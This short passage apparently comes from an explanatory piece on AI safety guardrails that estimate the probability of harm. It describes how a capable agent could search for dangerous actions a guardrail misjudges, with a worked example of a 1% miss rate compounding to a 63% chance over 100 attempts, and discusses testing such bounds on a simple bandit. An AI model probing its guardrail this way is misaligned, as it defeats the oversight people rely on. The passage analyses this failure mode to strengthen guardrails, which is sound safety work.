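A general agent could also search for actions that the guardrail misjudges. If the guardrail had an independent 1% chance of missing each dangerous action, an agent that proposed 100 of them would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The risk estimate therefore has to be accurate for the actions a capable agent would select, not only for typical ones.

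The exploding bandit, used to test the 2024 harm bounds, was far simpler. A computer could calculate its exact posterior, so the test did not show whether a neural network can learn a posterior or recognise harm in an open-ended task. The 2026 work on an honest predictor addresses how the posterior is learned, with a proof that relies on the assumptions described earlier.
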